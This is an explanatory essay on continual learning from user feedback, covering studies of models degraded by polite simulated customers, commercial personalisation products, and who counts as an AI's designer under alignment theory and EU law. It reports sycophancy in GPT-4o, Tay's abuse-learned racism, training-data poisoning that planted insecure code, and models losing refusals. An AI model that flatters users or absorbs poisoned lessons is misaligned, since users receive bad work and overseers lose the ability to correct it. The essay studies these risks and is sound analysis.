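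In the game Frozen Lake, the model had to work out the rules and cross a grid without falling into holes. Its success rate rose as it collected more lessons, then levelled off as they filled the context window. Training the lessons into the weights removed that limit, and the trained model outperformed the one that still had them in its context window. By the third round, a model with 1.7 billion weights needed responses only about 70% as long as at first. Compared with training on responses the model had not written, the method also better preserved its ability to follow unrelated instructions. Each round used 1,280 to 6,400 games, far more than one person would play.

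### Which lessons should apply to everyone?

A user's message can contain several lessons at once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split each message into parts and compare every part with the original request:

| Label | Meaning | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every valid answer to the request would have this property | Correcting a wrong fact | A new default |
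| Spec | Some valid answers would have it and others would not | Asking for an analogy with a kitchen | When to add such a refinement |
| Null | It gives no clear guidance on the original request | Asking for an unrelated poem | Nothing |

Li and colleagues then train two adapters on the same frozen model. The Generalist learns from the fixes and writes an answer. The Specialist reads the request and the answer and decides whether an optional refinement is missing. If so, it writes guidance, and the Generalist revises the answer once. They report strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback.

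Under this scheme, the complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan would be a Spec, so it should not make pasta recipes vegan for everyone. But the Specialist receives no information about who is asking, so if the same person requests another recipe next month without mentioning their diet, the system will need a memory or a personal adapter to provide a vegan one. The method also relies on the original model to sort the feedback, so a sorting mistake could become a new default for everyone.

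### When a model learns from polite users

People often thank an assistant that has failed them, so their reactions are a less reliable training signal than feedback from a game, which shows immediately when the player has fallen into a hole. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on users' reactions every night.

The model had 600 million weights, few enough to run on a phone. Each day it attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Each night, the system trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. Kongsilp tested the model on 50 other shopping tasks, every morning at first. The experiments included 127 of these runs, some lasting a simulated year.

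The first experiment compared different judges. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100.

| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome of the purchase | 63 |
| The customer's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the customer | 23 |
| Nothing, because the model did not train | 14 |

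When the model judged itself, it reached 55 by day 7 and then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp ran five copies for a year, each judging itself after hearing the customer. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and finished at 5, below where they had started. A copy that trained on true outcomes finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect older learning, and the scores declined with all four.

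Kongsilp then used a separate frozen model as the judge, which read only the customer's request and reaction. One version of this judge scored politeness as approval. In one case, a customer asked for size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the shopping model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs with this judge trained on one to three such failures on the first night. By the next day their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. A run had so few training examples on its first night that one failure could make up most of the training.

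A later version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of those four runs' lessons had been failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used true outcomes, but Kongsilp has not established whether that caused the decline.

The failures were worse when the customer could not see what the model had done. In a customer service test, the model changed bookings and orders in a database hidden from the customer. Another AI model played the customers, who thanked it for work it had not completed. About 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The table shows how a larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, changed over 30 days in which it practised airline and retail tasks but never telecom.

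| Source of lessons | Airline tasks completed | Retail tasks completed | Telecom tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The drop in telecom suggests that a model can get worse even when developers check every lesson. The lessons in the first row were all correct, but nearly three-quarters came from airline tasks, and the model seems to have lost ability in other areas. The retail changes are small enough to be chance.

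These models were small and their customers were simulated, and a larger model might judge its own work better. In the shop, the models mainly learned to finish a purchase, and those that collapsed had largely stopped buying anything. Copying a wrong example might do less damage to a subtler skill. Still, of the 20 shop runs that used a separate judge, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

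Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and learning nothing from unclear reactions. Later behaviour might be better evidence, since a customer who politely accepts the wrong shoes may still return them. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they asked shoppers to rate an adviser again after seeing the product.

### What companies were offering by late 2026

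The best-known assistants adapt to individuals mainly through stored text, such as ChatGPT's memory and Claude Code's notes. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes First Person Labs, a new company that thinks models can become more personal than these assistants. This is the company's ambition and does not show that its approach works.

Businesses can already change the weights of some models. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft expanded Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, in November 2026. A firm's experts can rate and comment on records of what an agent did, and the firm can use reinforcement learning to adapt some models to its own data. Foundry measures quality, safety, speed and cost, and each improved version becomes the baseline for the next. The expert rating feature was still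 in preview.

Engram aims to go further. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin say they train models for teams, mostly with adapters, on each team's documents and conversations with AI agents. They started with teams because teams have years of organised records. Lin imagines a world in which "everybody has their own model", and the company's slogan is that its models are always training.

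Biderman says that a model trained this way can need 100 times fewer tokens, because it doesn't have to search for and reread the same files. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, an Engram customer, gives a more modest figure. He says in a launch announcement republished by KBEW 98 Country that Engram's models approach the quality of the best models with about a tenth of the tokens. Notion was still testing them, and AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram's work with Microsoft 365 as a pilot. These early reports are about efficiency and don't show what happens to a team's model after a year of updates, which is when Kongsilp's small models did worst.

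Biderman thinks the largest AI companies are also working on continual learning, but treat it more as a product feature while they focus on building one very capable general model. Engram's method requires direct access to a model's weights, so open models are the easiest for the company to use.

### One model for all, or one each?

A developer can let everyone's feedback change one model, give each user a separate model, or keep a shared core and train a personal layer for each user. These arrangements spread mistakes differently:

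| Arrangement | Who is affected by a bad lesson | Who can test the result | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Everyone who gets the update | The developer, before release | The developer, by restoring an earlier version for everyone |
| A separate model for each user | That user and anyone who relies on the model's work | The developer can run automated tests; the user may notice changes | Whoever holds earlier copies |
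| A shared core with a personal layer | That user, unless the developer also trains the core on the lesson | The developer can test the core thoroughly and the layers automatically | The developer or user, by switching off the layer, if the product allows it |

Engram's models for teams are closest to the last arrangement, but with a team instead of a single user. One colleague's bad habits could therefore affect the rest of the team, much as they can through a shared instruction file.

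A personal layer is easier to remove than a change spread throughout a model, because the core is intact. But switching it off removes everything useful the model has learned about the user. Restoring an earlier copy loses less, but requires knowing when the trouble began. The bad lesson may also remain in the stored examples. One of Kongsilp's collapsed runs stayed at 0 for two months while its nightly training kept replaying the failures that had ruined it.

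Users may not be able to tell what needs undoing. The comic writer from the previous section could find and delete a note saying that editors dislike humour, but in an adapter the same lesson would be spread over thousands of numbers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) says that people already see little of how personalised systems represent them and can do little to correct it. Moving that representation from notes into weights would make the problem worse, unless the company also kept a readable record of what the model had learned.

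Frequent updates multiply the number of models to test. Suppose a service updated each user's model once a minute:

```
60 updates an hour × 24 hours = 1,440 versions per user per day
1,440 × 1,000,000 users = 1.44 billion versions per day
```

A developer that releases a single model has one version to test. Cursor's cycle produces about five versions a day, and all its users share them. But if each person's model updated every minute, it would change ten times during a ten-minute test, unless the service held back each update until it passed.

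Frequent updates would also make rare faults common. If each update independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously damaging a model, a developer releasing one update a month would probably never see the fault. A user whose model changed every minute would go through 10,080 updates in a week, and the chance of at least one damaging update would be 1 − 0.9999^10,080, or about 63%. The real chance could be much higher or lower, but a failure rate that is acceptable for monthly updates may be far too high for constant ones.

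### Can a model unlearn its safety training?

Further training can weaken safe behaviour, even when nobody intends it to. For example, Williams and colleagues took a model that had already been through safety training and trained it on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to encourage harmful urges.

Kongsilp's customer service test suggests another way this can happen. In some of the airline tasks, the model was supposed to refuse the customer's request because it broke the airline's rules. Before the model trained on any reactions, the judge detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Customers may well have been less grateful for a correct refusal than for a promise the model could not keep. After training on such reactions, two of the three larger models completed no airline tasks, so they had also lost any correct refusals they made at the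 start. Kongsilp did not measure refusals separately, but the result fits what Meta found when it rewarded hearts, which users rarely gave to a refusal.

Forgetting could also make a model less safe, even if none of its feedback is misleading. Most people never ask an assistant for help with a serious crime, so a model learning from ordinary use would rarely practise refusing. Kongsilp's models lost much of their skill at telecom tasks, which they never practised, even though their lessons on other tasks were correct. Refusals might fade in the same way, though safety training may be harder to forget than a small model's skill with phone plans.

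Freezing the core does not solve this. In Kongsilp's study, the original weights never changed, but the models still collapsed because the adapter changed their output. Freezing only made it possible to recover the old model. Li and colleagues add some protection during training through a second loss term, which penalises the Generalist for moving away from the original model's behaviour except where a Fix calls for it. A developer could give this term more weight on dangerous subjects, but the model would then learn more slowly about them.

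The judge also needs protection from the model it scores. Kongsilp kept the judge separate and frozen so that the learning model could not change the scoring or make it more lenient, though the judge still made mistakes.

Tests before each update would catch many failures if they cover abilities the user hasn't used lately. But if each version becomes the baseline for the next, as in Foundry, small losses can add up. If the test allows a 1% loss per update, a model could lose about 39% of its original performance over 50 updates (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). Comparing every version with the original release as well would reveal this drift.

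When a test fails, the developer has to find what the model learned that caused the failure. Arjun Karanam of the start-up Trajectory recommends full traceability and tests drawn from real use, according to Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*. A record of which conversations went into which update would let a developer remove the bad ones and train again from the last good version. The developer would also have to keep those conversations, which some users would rather have deleted.

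### Should the weights stay fixed?

People who want models to learn on the job argue that a lack of intelligence is no longer the main limit on AI. Lin says a model can be brilliant in general and still not understand a particular company, because the relevant knowledge is private and will never appear in a public training set. Companies also want the same task done in different ways, so a model cannot learn one answer that is right for all of them. An employee who has spent several years at a company knows this private information and how the company wants its work done without looking them up.

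People who prefer fixed weights can answer that good notes would do most of this. Notes are easy to read, correct and delete, and the tested model underneath stays the same. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares them to the diaries and whiteboards that help people with amnesia function without forming new memories. Biderman agrees that notes will remain useful and that facts that change often are hard to train into weights. For example, if a company moves its weekly meeting from Monday to Tuesday, editing a calendar is much easier than editing a model.

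Notes have limits. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, adding more notes eventually stopped helping, while training them into the model's weights produced further gains. Biderman expects people and companies to generate tens of millions of tokens a day, which would be expensive to search and confusing for a model to read. Some skills are also hard to write down. The comic writer could save a note asking for blunt criticism, but no note would convey the sense of their humour that a good editor gets from reading a hundred drafts.

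The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of knowledge are worth training into a model's weights despite the loss of control. A skill that the user can check, such as writing code that passes the firm's tests, is a fairly good candidate because failed attempts can be excluded from the training data. Personal advice is a poor candidate because the user often cannot tell whether it was good and may thank the assistant either way. If the model learned the wrong thing, the user would also have no stored note to delete.

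## Does a user who shapes an AI count as one of its designers?

Dung's definition ties alignment to what an AI's designers want. The definition is easy to apply when the developer makes every decision, but when users can also change the system, it is unclear whose wishes count.

If users who shape an AI count as its designers, and Tay really did learn to be racist from its abusers, then Tay was aligned with some of its designers, because it turned out the way they wanted. If only the developer counts as a designer, a private model that has spent years learning one writer's taste, and does just what that writer wants, may count as misaligned whenever the developer disagrees with the writer.

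Neither result is a contradiction. "Aligned" in Dung's sense does not mean good, so calling Tay aligned with its trolls would not excuse its tweets. The difficulty is practical, because a developer that sets out to build an aligned AI has to know whose wishes to match. When users were campaigning for GPT-4o and OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT less flattering, no single version could have matched everyone's wishes.

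### Aligned with whom?

*Clarifying "AI alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines alignment in terms of an AI's operator, not its designers. An AI is aligned with an operator, H, when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The operator is the person or organisation the AI works for, and may have had no part in building it.

If an AI is aligned with H when it tries to do what H wants, the same AI can be aligned with one party and misaligned with another. When a troll told Tay to repeat a slur and it obeyed, it did what the troll wanted, against Microsoft's wishes. Calling Tay aligned with the troll and misaligned with Microsoft is consistent, but somebody still has to decide who H is. ChatGPT works for OpenAI and for each of its users, and any of them could be H under this definition.

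The word "trying" also matters. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted.

What a person wants is ambiguous too, as Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. An AI could follow a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their interests, or moral values. These can differ. The comic writer from the earlier sections asks for an honest verdict on a story and gives a thumbs-up to praise, but if better informed might have preferred to hear that the middle drags. A model trained on ratings learns mainly from the thumbs-up. Counting the writer as a designer would not settle which of Gabriel's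 options the model should follow.

Gabriel's larger argument is about whose values should count. People disagree deeply about morality, and Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles for AI that people with different outlooks could accept as fair, without one group imposing its view on the rest. Dung's question is separate, because a company could unfairly shut users out of the design and still get an AI that does exactly what the company wanted.

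### Four answers and four cases

"Designer" could mean at least four things. It could mean whoever sets the learning rule, with users being only part of what the AI learns from. It could mean anyone whose actions cause a lasting change in the AI. It could mean only people who intend the change and roughly understand what it will do. Or it could mean a limited role that whoever is responsible for the system grants to others.

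| Who is a designer? | Tay's abusers | People who clicked thumbs-up in ChatGPT in 2025 | A user who edits the assistant's memory | The owner of a model that learns only from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets the learning rule | No, Microsoft was | No, OpenAI was | Barely: the user can turn memory off, but the developer decides how it works | Only if the owner also chose how the model learns |
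| Anyone who causes a lasting change | Only if Tay learned from them, which outsiders cannot establish | Yes, to a tiny degree, if OpenAI trained on their ratings | Yes, for their own assistant | Yes, and after release almost nobody else is |
| Anyone who intends the change and roughly understands it | Some of them, if Tay learned | Hardly any | Yes | Partly: the owner wants it to learn but cannot foresee every lesson |
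| Anyone who has been given the role | No | No, OpenAI wanted their opinions but kept the decision | Yes, within the developer's limits | Yes, with limits that depend on who runs the model |

The user who edits a memory is the easiest case to classify, and the one that matters least to other people. The people who clicked thumbs-up are much harder to classify, because together they may have changed an assistant that hundreds of millions of people used, though hardly any of them meant to.

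### Whoever sets the learning rule

A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes in the AI. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, the rule sets which reactions count, how the developer scores them and how much weight each score gets relative to the others. A user's reaction has no effect on the model until somebody has made these choices. A developer could even make a thumbs-up count against the answer it was given to.

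OpenAI seemed to accept this view of its position after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It wrote that user feedback was critical to its decisions, but that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and it did not suggest that users who had liked the flattering answers were to blame.

Ethayarajh and colleagues invented KTO, but that does not make them designers of every model trained with it. The designer must be whoever applies a learning rule to a particular system. Users do a little designing in this sense when they switch memory on or opt out of training.

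Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people normally hold somebody responsible for a machine only if that person could know how it would behave and had control over it. The behavior of a machine that keeps learning after release depends on what it encounters, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it, even in principle. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what these machines do, and that society must either stop using them or accept this gap in responsibility.

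If Matthias is right, setting a learning rule is design only in a limited sense. Microsoft would have started a process whose outcome depended on strangers.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) resist this conclusion in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*. They describe an artificial agent as running on a table that determines what it does in each situation. A user sees only the agent's behaviour, while a designer can look at the table. They argue that the designer is fully responsible for the agent if nothing can modify the table, and keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table as it learns. That seems right for a case like Tay's, because Microsoft chose to release the bot to the public, however little it could predict about a particular tweet.

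A developer can also have some control over a system without being able to predict what it will do. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had foreseen how its chatbot would behave, but each could stop it. Matthias's responsibility gap looks widest for a model that keeps learning on its owner's computer, where the developer can't see what has happened or restore an earlier copy.

This answer is hardest to believe for that private model. Suppose a company spends a month writing a learning rule and sells the resulting model to a novelist, who trains it for ten years. Almost everything distinctive about the model comes from the novelist, yet whether it was aligned would depend only on what the company wanted.

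The company could reply that it wants the model to match the novelist, so the novelist's wishes do count, but they would count only as long as the company wanted this. If a new manager decided that the company's models should discourage gloomy fiction, the novelist's model would become misaligned without any change to its weights. A defender can accept this, since on Dung's definition any AI can become misaligned when its designers change their minds. But it is a lot to accept that the person who trained the model for ten years has no say of their own in what counts as aligned.

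### Anyone who causes a lasting change

Design researchers have long doubted that a product is finished when it leaves the factory. Redström (2008), in *RE:Definitions of use*, contrasts the use that designers define in advance with the use that people define by using a thing. Von Hippel (2005), in *Democratizing Innovation*, collected surveys from several fields in which 10% to nearly 40% of users had developed or modified products for themselves. Manufacturers sometimes copied what these users had made.

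People can change an AI that learns from use without intending to, unlike the products von Hippel studied. The broadest answer is that everyone who changes the AI is one of its designers. The advantage of this answer is that it follows the actual causes. If ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people, an explanation of why it did so has to include the people who gave the ratings.

Counting everyone who shapes an AI as one of its designers includes far too many people. It includes a child who hits the thumbs-down button by accident and an attacker who plants a false memory in somebody else's agent. Unless the definition covers only changes after release, it also includes everyone whose writing went into pre-training. These people want incompatible things, so every widely used AI would be misaligned with some of its designers, and the word "misaligned" would no longer help anyone tell a decent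 assistant from a bad one.

Some users can influence a model far more than others. One simulated attacker was enough to make Hillel and colleagues' model write insecure code, outweighing everybody else on that subject. This complicates the argument that design comes in degrees. If an update draws on 10 million ratings that all count equally, each has a ten-millionth of the influence, and the developer can follow the general trend without worrying about stray clicks. But if a designer's wishes counted in proportion to their influence, the attacker would be the chief designer of the code the model writes, and the security flaw would be evidence of alignment.

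Design power is the right thing to look for when tracing how an AI came to behave as it does, but it is a poor guide to whose wishes the AI is supposed to match.

### Someone who means to change it

In ordinary speech, a designer has a result in mind. Someone who spills paint on a dress has changed how it looks, but nobody would call them its designer. On the stricter answer, therefore, a user counts as a designer only if the user intends to shape the AI and roughly understands what the result will be.

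A user who shapes an AI counts as one of its designers if they intend to change how it behaves later and know what they are changing. Most people who pressed thumbs-up in 2025 met neither condition, since they were only reacting to one answer. A user who corrects a saved memory meets both. If the AI saves a user's passing remark without the user noticing, that user does not qualify, even if the saved note has the same effect as a correction.

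Users of AI companions, chatbots that people often treat as friends or romantic partners, are a more awkward case. In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2025), Fan and colleagues analysed 77 social media posts about companions that had made discriminatory remarks and interviewed 20 experienced users. Many users tried to correct the companion themselves, and the researchers identified seven strategies, including gentle persuasion and expressing anger.

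These users certainly meant to change the companion's values, but it is less clear how well they understood their effect on it. Arguing with a chatbot may change its memory, give the company training data or affect only the current chat, and the chatbot's next reply could look the same in all three cases. A troll who had read on 4chan that a certain phrase worked on Tay had better grounds for predicting the result. If Tay did learn, the trolls who set out to make it racist may therefore pass this test more easily than people who try to talk a companion out of racism.

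That result is unpleasant but tolerable, because designing something is not a virtue. A more serious problem for the test is that developers often fail it too. Meta never meant its chatbot to keep saying goodbye, and OpenAI misjudged its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If designers have to understand what a change will do, perhaps nobody designed GPT-4o's flattery. That would open another responsibility gap like the one Matthias described, this time with no designer whose wishes the model could fail to match.

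The answer still holds if it applies to whole systems as well as to their separate features. An architect who designs a house with a leaky roof is still its architect, and the leak is a fault because the architect wanted the house to be dry. Similarly, OpenAI set out to build an assistant and had a fair idea of what it wanted that assistant to be like. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the company's own specification prohibited the sort of sycophancy that the April update produced. OpenAI was therefore the model's designer, and the flattery was misaligned by a standard that OpenAI had already published.

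If designing requires intention and understanding, users design only the parts of an AI that they knowingly change. A writer who saves a request for blunt criticism has designed that one preference and nothing else about the assistant. This is a sensible description of what the writer did, but it does not establish that the assistant ought to comply, because a user who knowingly saves a request for help poisoning a neighbour has the same intention and understanding.

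### A role with limits

If intending to shape an AI isn't enough to make a user one of its designers, the developer's permission could be the missing condition. A user would then be a designer only of the changes the developer allows, much as a tenant may paint the walls but not knock them down if the landlord has agreed only to painting.

Von Hippel describes a commercial precedent in custom computer chips. Chip makers used to have to find out in detail what each customer needed, which was slow and costly because such knowledge is hard to pass on. Some makers began giving customers software to design circuits themselves, within the limits of what the factory could produce. The customers were designing chips, even though the maker had decided in advance which designs were possible.

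An assistant's settings are a toolkit of this kind. If being a designer is a role, the standard for alignment can vary by topic. The assistant should follow the user's wishes on how bluntly to criticise a story, and the developer's on whether to explain how to make a nerve agent. Raters don't have this role unless the developer has given them a decision to make. OpenAI's account of April 2025 treats users' ratings as evidence rather than authority, in the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

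Critics can fairly object that this definition lets the developer decide whose wishes count when its AI is judged. A company could let users control only the AI's use of emoji, keep control of everything else and declare the AI perfectly aligned. Many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o had relied on it for months, but the definition benefits OpenAI by making their wishes irrelevant because OpenAI never gave them a say.

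The reply is to separate alignment from fairness, as Dung and Gabriel both do in different ways. Just as a court can correctly apply an unjust law, an assistant can match everyone's allotted role even when the roles are unfair. The protesters' real grievance was about the size of their role, and they can press it without showing that the model was misaligned.

I think an honest answer also requires the developer to set out the roles before users change the AI. Otherwise, it can decide afterward whether they were partners or attackers based on whether it likes what they taught the AI. For example, Microsoft invited the public to make Tay smarter, then called what some of them did an attack.

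This answer also requires somebody to be responsible for the system, because otherwise nobody can grant the role. It would fail if Matthias's responsibility gap were real and complete. Grodzinsky and colleagues' argument supports the answer for a service that a company runs. When someone downloads an open model and trains it at home, the owner is more plausibly the responsible party, whatever a court might decide, and would in effect be granting the role to themselves. Despite these problems, this answer gives the most usable verdicts of the four, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down something close to it.

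### What Claude and ChatGPT let users adjust

Both companies rank three parties: themselves, the businesses that build products on their models, and users. Anthropic calls the businesses "operators", a word Christiano uses differently. OpenAI calls them "developers", although these businesses do not train the models.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to treat a business like a fairly trusted employer and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses can adjust Claude within them, and users can adjust it within what the business allows.

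A user can ask Claude to swear or give harsh feedback unless the business deploying Claude has ruled it out. A user who is talking about personal troubles can also tell it to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of danger. A business can give its users more freedom than this, up to its own level of trust, but it can't turn Claude against them. For example, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic also wants Claude to be warier of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful. No one can waive a short list of absolute prohibitions.

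A person's authority with Claude depends on their role in the conversation. An Anthropic employee who chats with Claude through an ordinary app has a user's authority.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives each instruction a level of authority. The table describes the levels in the October 2025 version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the revision of 29 October 2026 and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

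| Level | What it contains | Can a user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules, mostly against serious harm and breaking the law | No |
| System | OpenAI's rules for particular products or groups, such as teenagers | No |
| Developer | Instructions from the business that built the product | No |
| User | Users' requests, and defaults that hold until somebody overrides them | Yes, by asking explicitly |
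| Guideline | Weak defaults | Yes, even without asking |

In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that, subject to the root rules, the document "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system level, the businesses and the end user. A defender of the role answer could have written the same sentence. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults after the revision. The revision also gave users more control by moving a principle about limiting an agent's side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted that, when an AI model was consulted on the point, its answer was that little had changed in practice.

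The two lowest levels differ in whether the user has to ask explicitly for a change. A user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it, but changing a user-level default takes an explicit request. For instance, the model should approach questions objectively, and Newsroom America reports that a user may ask it to argue from a particular perspective. The model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it.

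OpenAI has extended this to memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) ("OpenAI's Model Spec now regulates remembering") summarises the new section. A request made in one situation should not become a standing preference unless the user says so. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. For example, if the comic writer asks for gentle comments after a bad week, the assistant should not still be giving gentle comments months later because of that request.

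OpenAI had already promised in 2025 that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above the guideline level. The company has in effect built the test of intention into a system of roles, since users can change more by stating a wish than by leaving the model to guess it. The new section also helps with understanding because, according to KIberblick, the model should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used stored context, and users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. As with earlier versions, OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow these rules.

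Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on Claude's character. Anthropic writes that adjustments by businesses and users don't change the underlying norms but provide context that changes what the best action is. A user who asks Claude for harsh feedback therefore gives it a reason to be harsh, while under OpenAI's approach the user is exercising a permission. The result would be the same in most chats, though it could differ when a request is allowed but unwise, because Claude has more room to weigh it.

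Neither ranking covers ratings, because both govern how a model should treat what people write to it, and a thumbs-up is not an instruction. Yet users affect one another most through ratings. ChatGPT should not comply when a user tells it to ignore a root rule, but ratings worked against refusals in Meta's experiment and against safety training in Williams and colleagues'. Through training, users can help weaken a rule that none of them has the authority to waive in conversation, and only the developer's own checks prevent this.

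### Approving of the method but not the result

A developer can approve of the way a model learns and still reject something it has learned. Whether approval of the method extends to the result depends on why the developer chose the method.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to criticise each writer's work as bluntly as that writer likes, and one writer turns out to enjoy insults. Staff who would hate such criticism can still agree that the assistant has done what the company wanted, because the company wanted writers to decide how blunt the criticism should be. Nobody at the company had insults in mind, just as the AI in Christiano's example may not know at first that its operator prefers oranges, but in both cases the aim was to provide whatever the person wanted.

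In 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings because it expected them to make the model more useful. When the ratings seemed to make it more flattering, having approved the method did not oblige OpenAI to accept the flattery.

The distinction removes much of the second half of the dilemma. A developer's dislike of what a user has taught an AI makes the AI misaligned only if the developer kept control of that subject instead of handing it over to the user.

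A developer can also approve of some of a model's traits and not others. When OpenAI went back to the March version of GPT-4o for its other strengths, it tolerated that version's flattery without endorsing it. Releasing a model or leaving it in place is therefore weak evidence that the developer approves of everything the model has learned.

Users face the same problem with models of their own. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes highly personalised models that emulate one user's values, with the aim of amplifying that person rather than replacing them. Even though somebody might want such a model because it learns only from them, it may not learn what they want. An owner who thanks the model out of politeness could leave it misaligned with them, just as simulated customers' polite thanks ruined some of Kongsilp's shopping models.

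An owner who notices this can at least object. Objecting is harder when the model has changed what the owner approves of, as the AI did with Bob and his conspiracy theories. If Bob owned the AI and was its designer, the AI could become aligned by changing what he approves of. *Towards user design?* (Redström, 2006) raises a related worry about design in general, asking whether designers who concentrate on users end up designing the users as well as the product.

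OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions do not address. A model that does this well might act on its prediction of what people would eventually want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to point out what a user may have overlooked, such as that they would probably regret an angry email, but not to treat its forecast of the user's eventual view as the user's decision. The same rule applies to instructions from businesses and from OpenAI itself, so the model may not assume in advance that its designers would approve.

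That rule restrains a model that guesses at approval, but it does less when the approval is real and the model has gradually produced it. After ten years with a private model that praised every draft, the novelist might sincerely believe that editing is for lesser writers and approve of everything the model had learned. Only the novelist of ten years earlier could have objected, and the model can no longer get feedback from that person.

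## Whom does the law treat as the maker of an AI that users have changed?

Lawmakers have had to distinguish makers from users without first settling who counts as a designer. The two are easy to distinguish for a kettle, which is finished when somebody buys it, but harder for an AI that keeps learning, which can become dangerous months after release, partly because of what its owner did.

Two European Union laws directly address who counts as the maker of an AI that users have changed. The AI Act sets safety duties for companies that supply certain AI systems, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product injures someone. The United States has no general law of this kind, so the question is decided mostly by courts and the regulators of particular products, such as medical software.

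### When a customer becomes the provider

Most duties in the AI Act fall on the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, excludes people who use AI only in their private lives, so someone who chats with an assistant at home is not a deployer.

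The strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment.

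Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer or other outsider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or who gives a high-risk purpose to an ordinary system, including a general-purpose assistant. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but must still give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

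CERRE, a think tank whose series on the AI Act had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The retailer's status is less clear if it only adjusts the scoring through settings the vendor supplied, though this could change who gets an interview.

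The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but it had not done so by June 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

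### Changes approved in advance

A hiring tool that learns from recruiters' decisions might change every week, and assessing each version from scratch would be impractical. The European Commission's *Recital 128* therefore exempts changes caused by continued learning from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The initial assessment then covers the learning process and its limits as well as the first version.

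Suppose a vendor plans to retrain its tool weekly and commits to an error rate below 5% for every group of applicants. A version with a 4% error rate needs no new assessment, but one with a 7% rate exceeds what the vendor assessed. CERRE applies the same reasoning to online learning from users' feedback. It also points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, so a vendor with loose limits could let its tool change a great deal without having to repeat the assessment.

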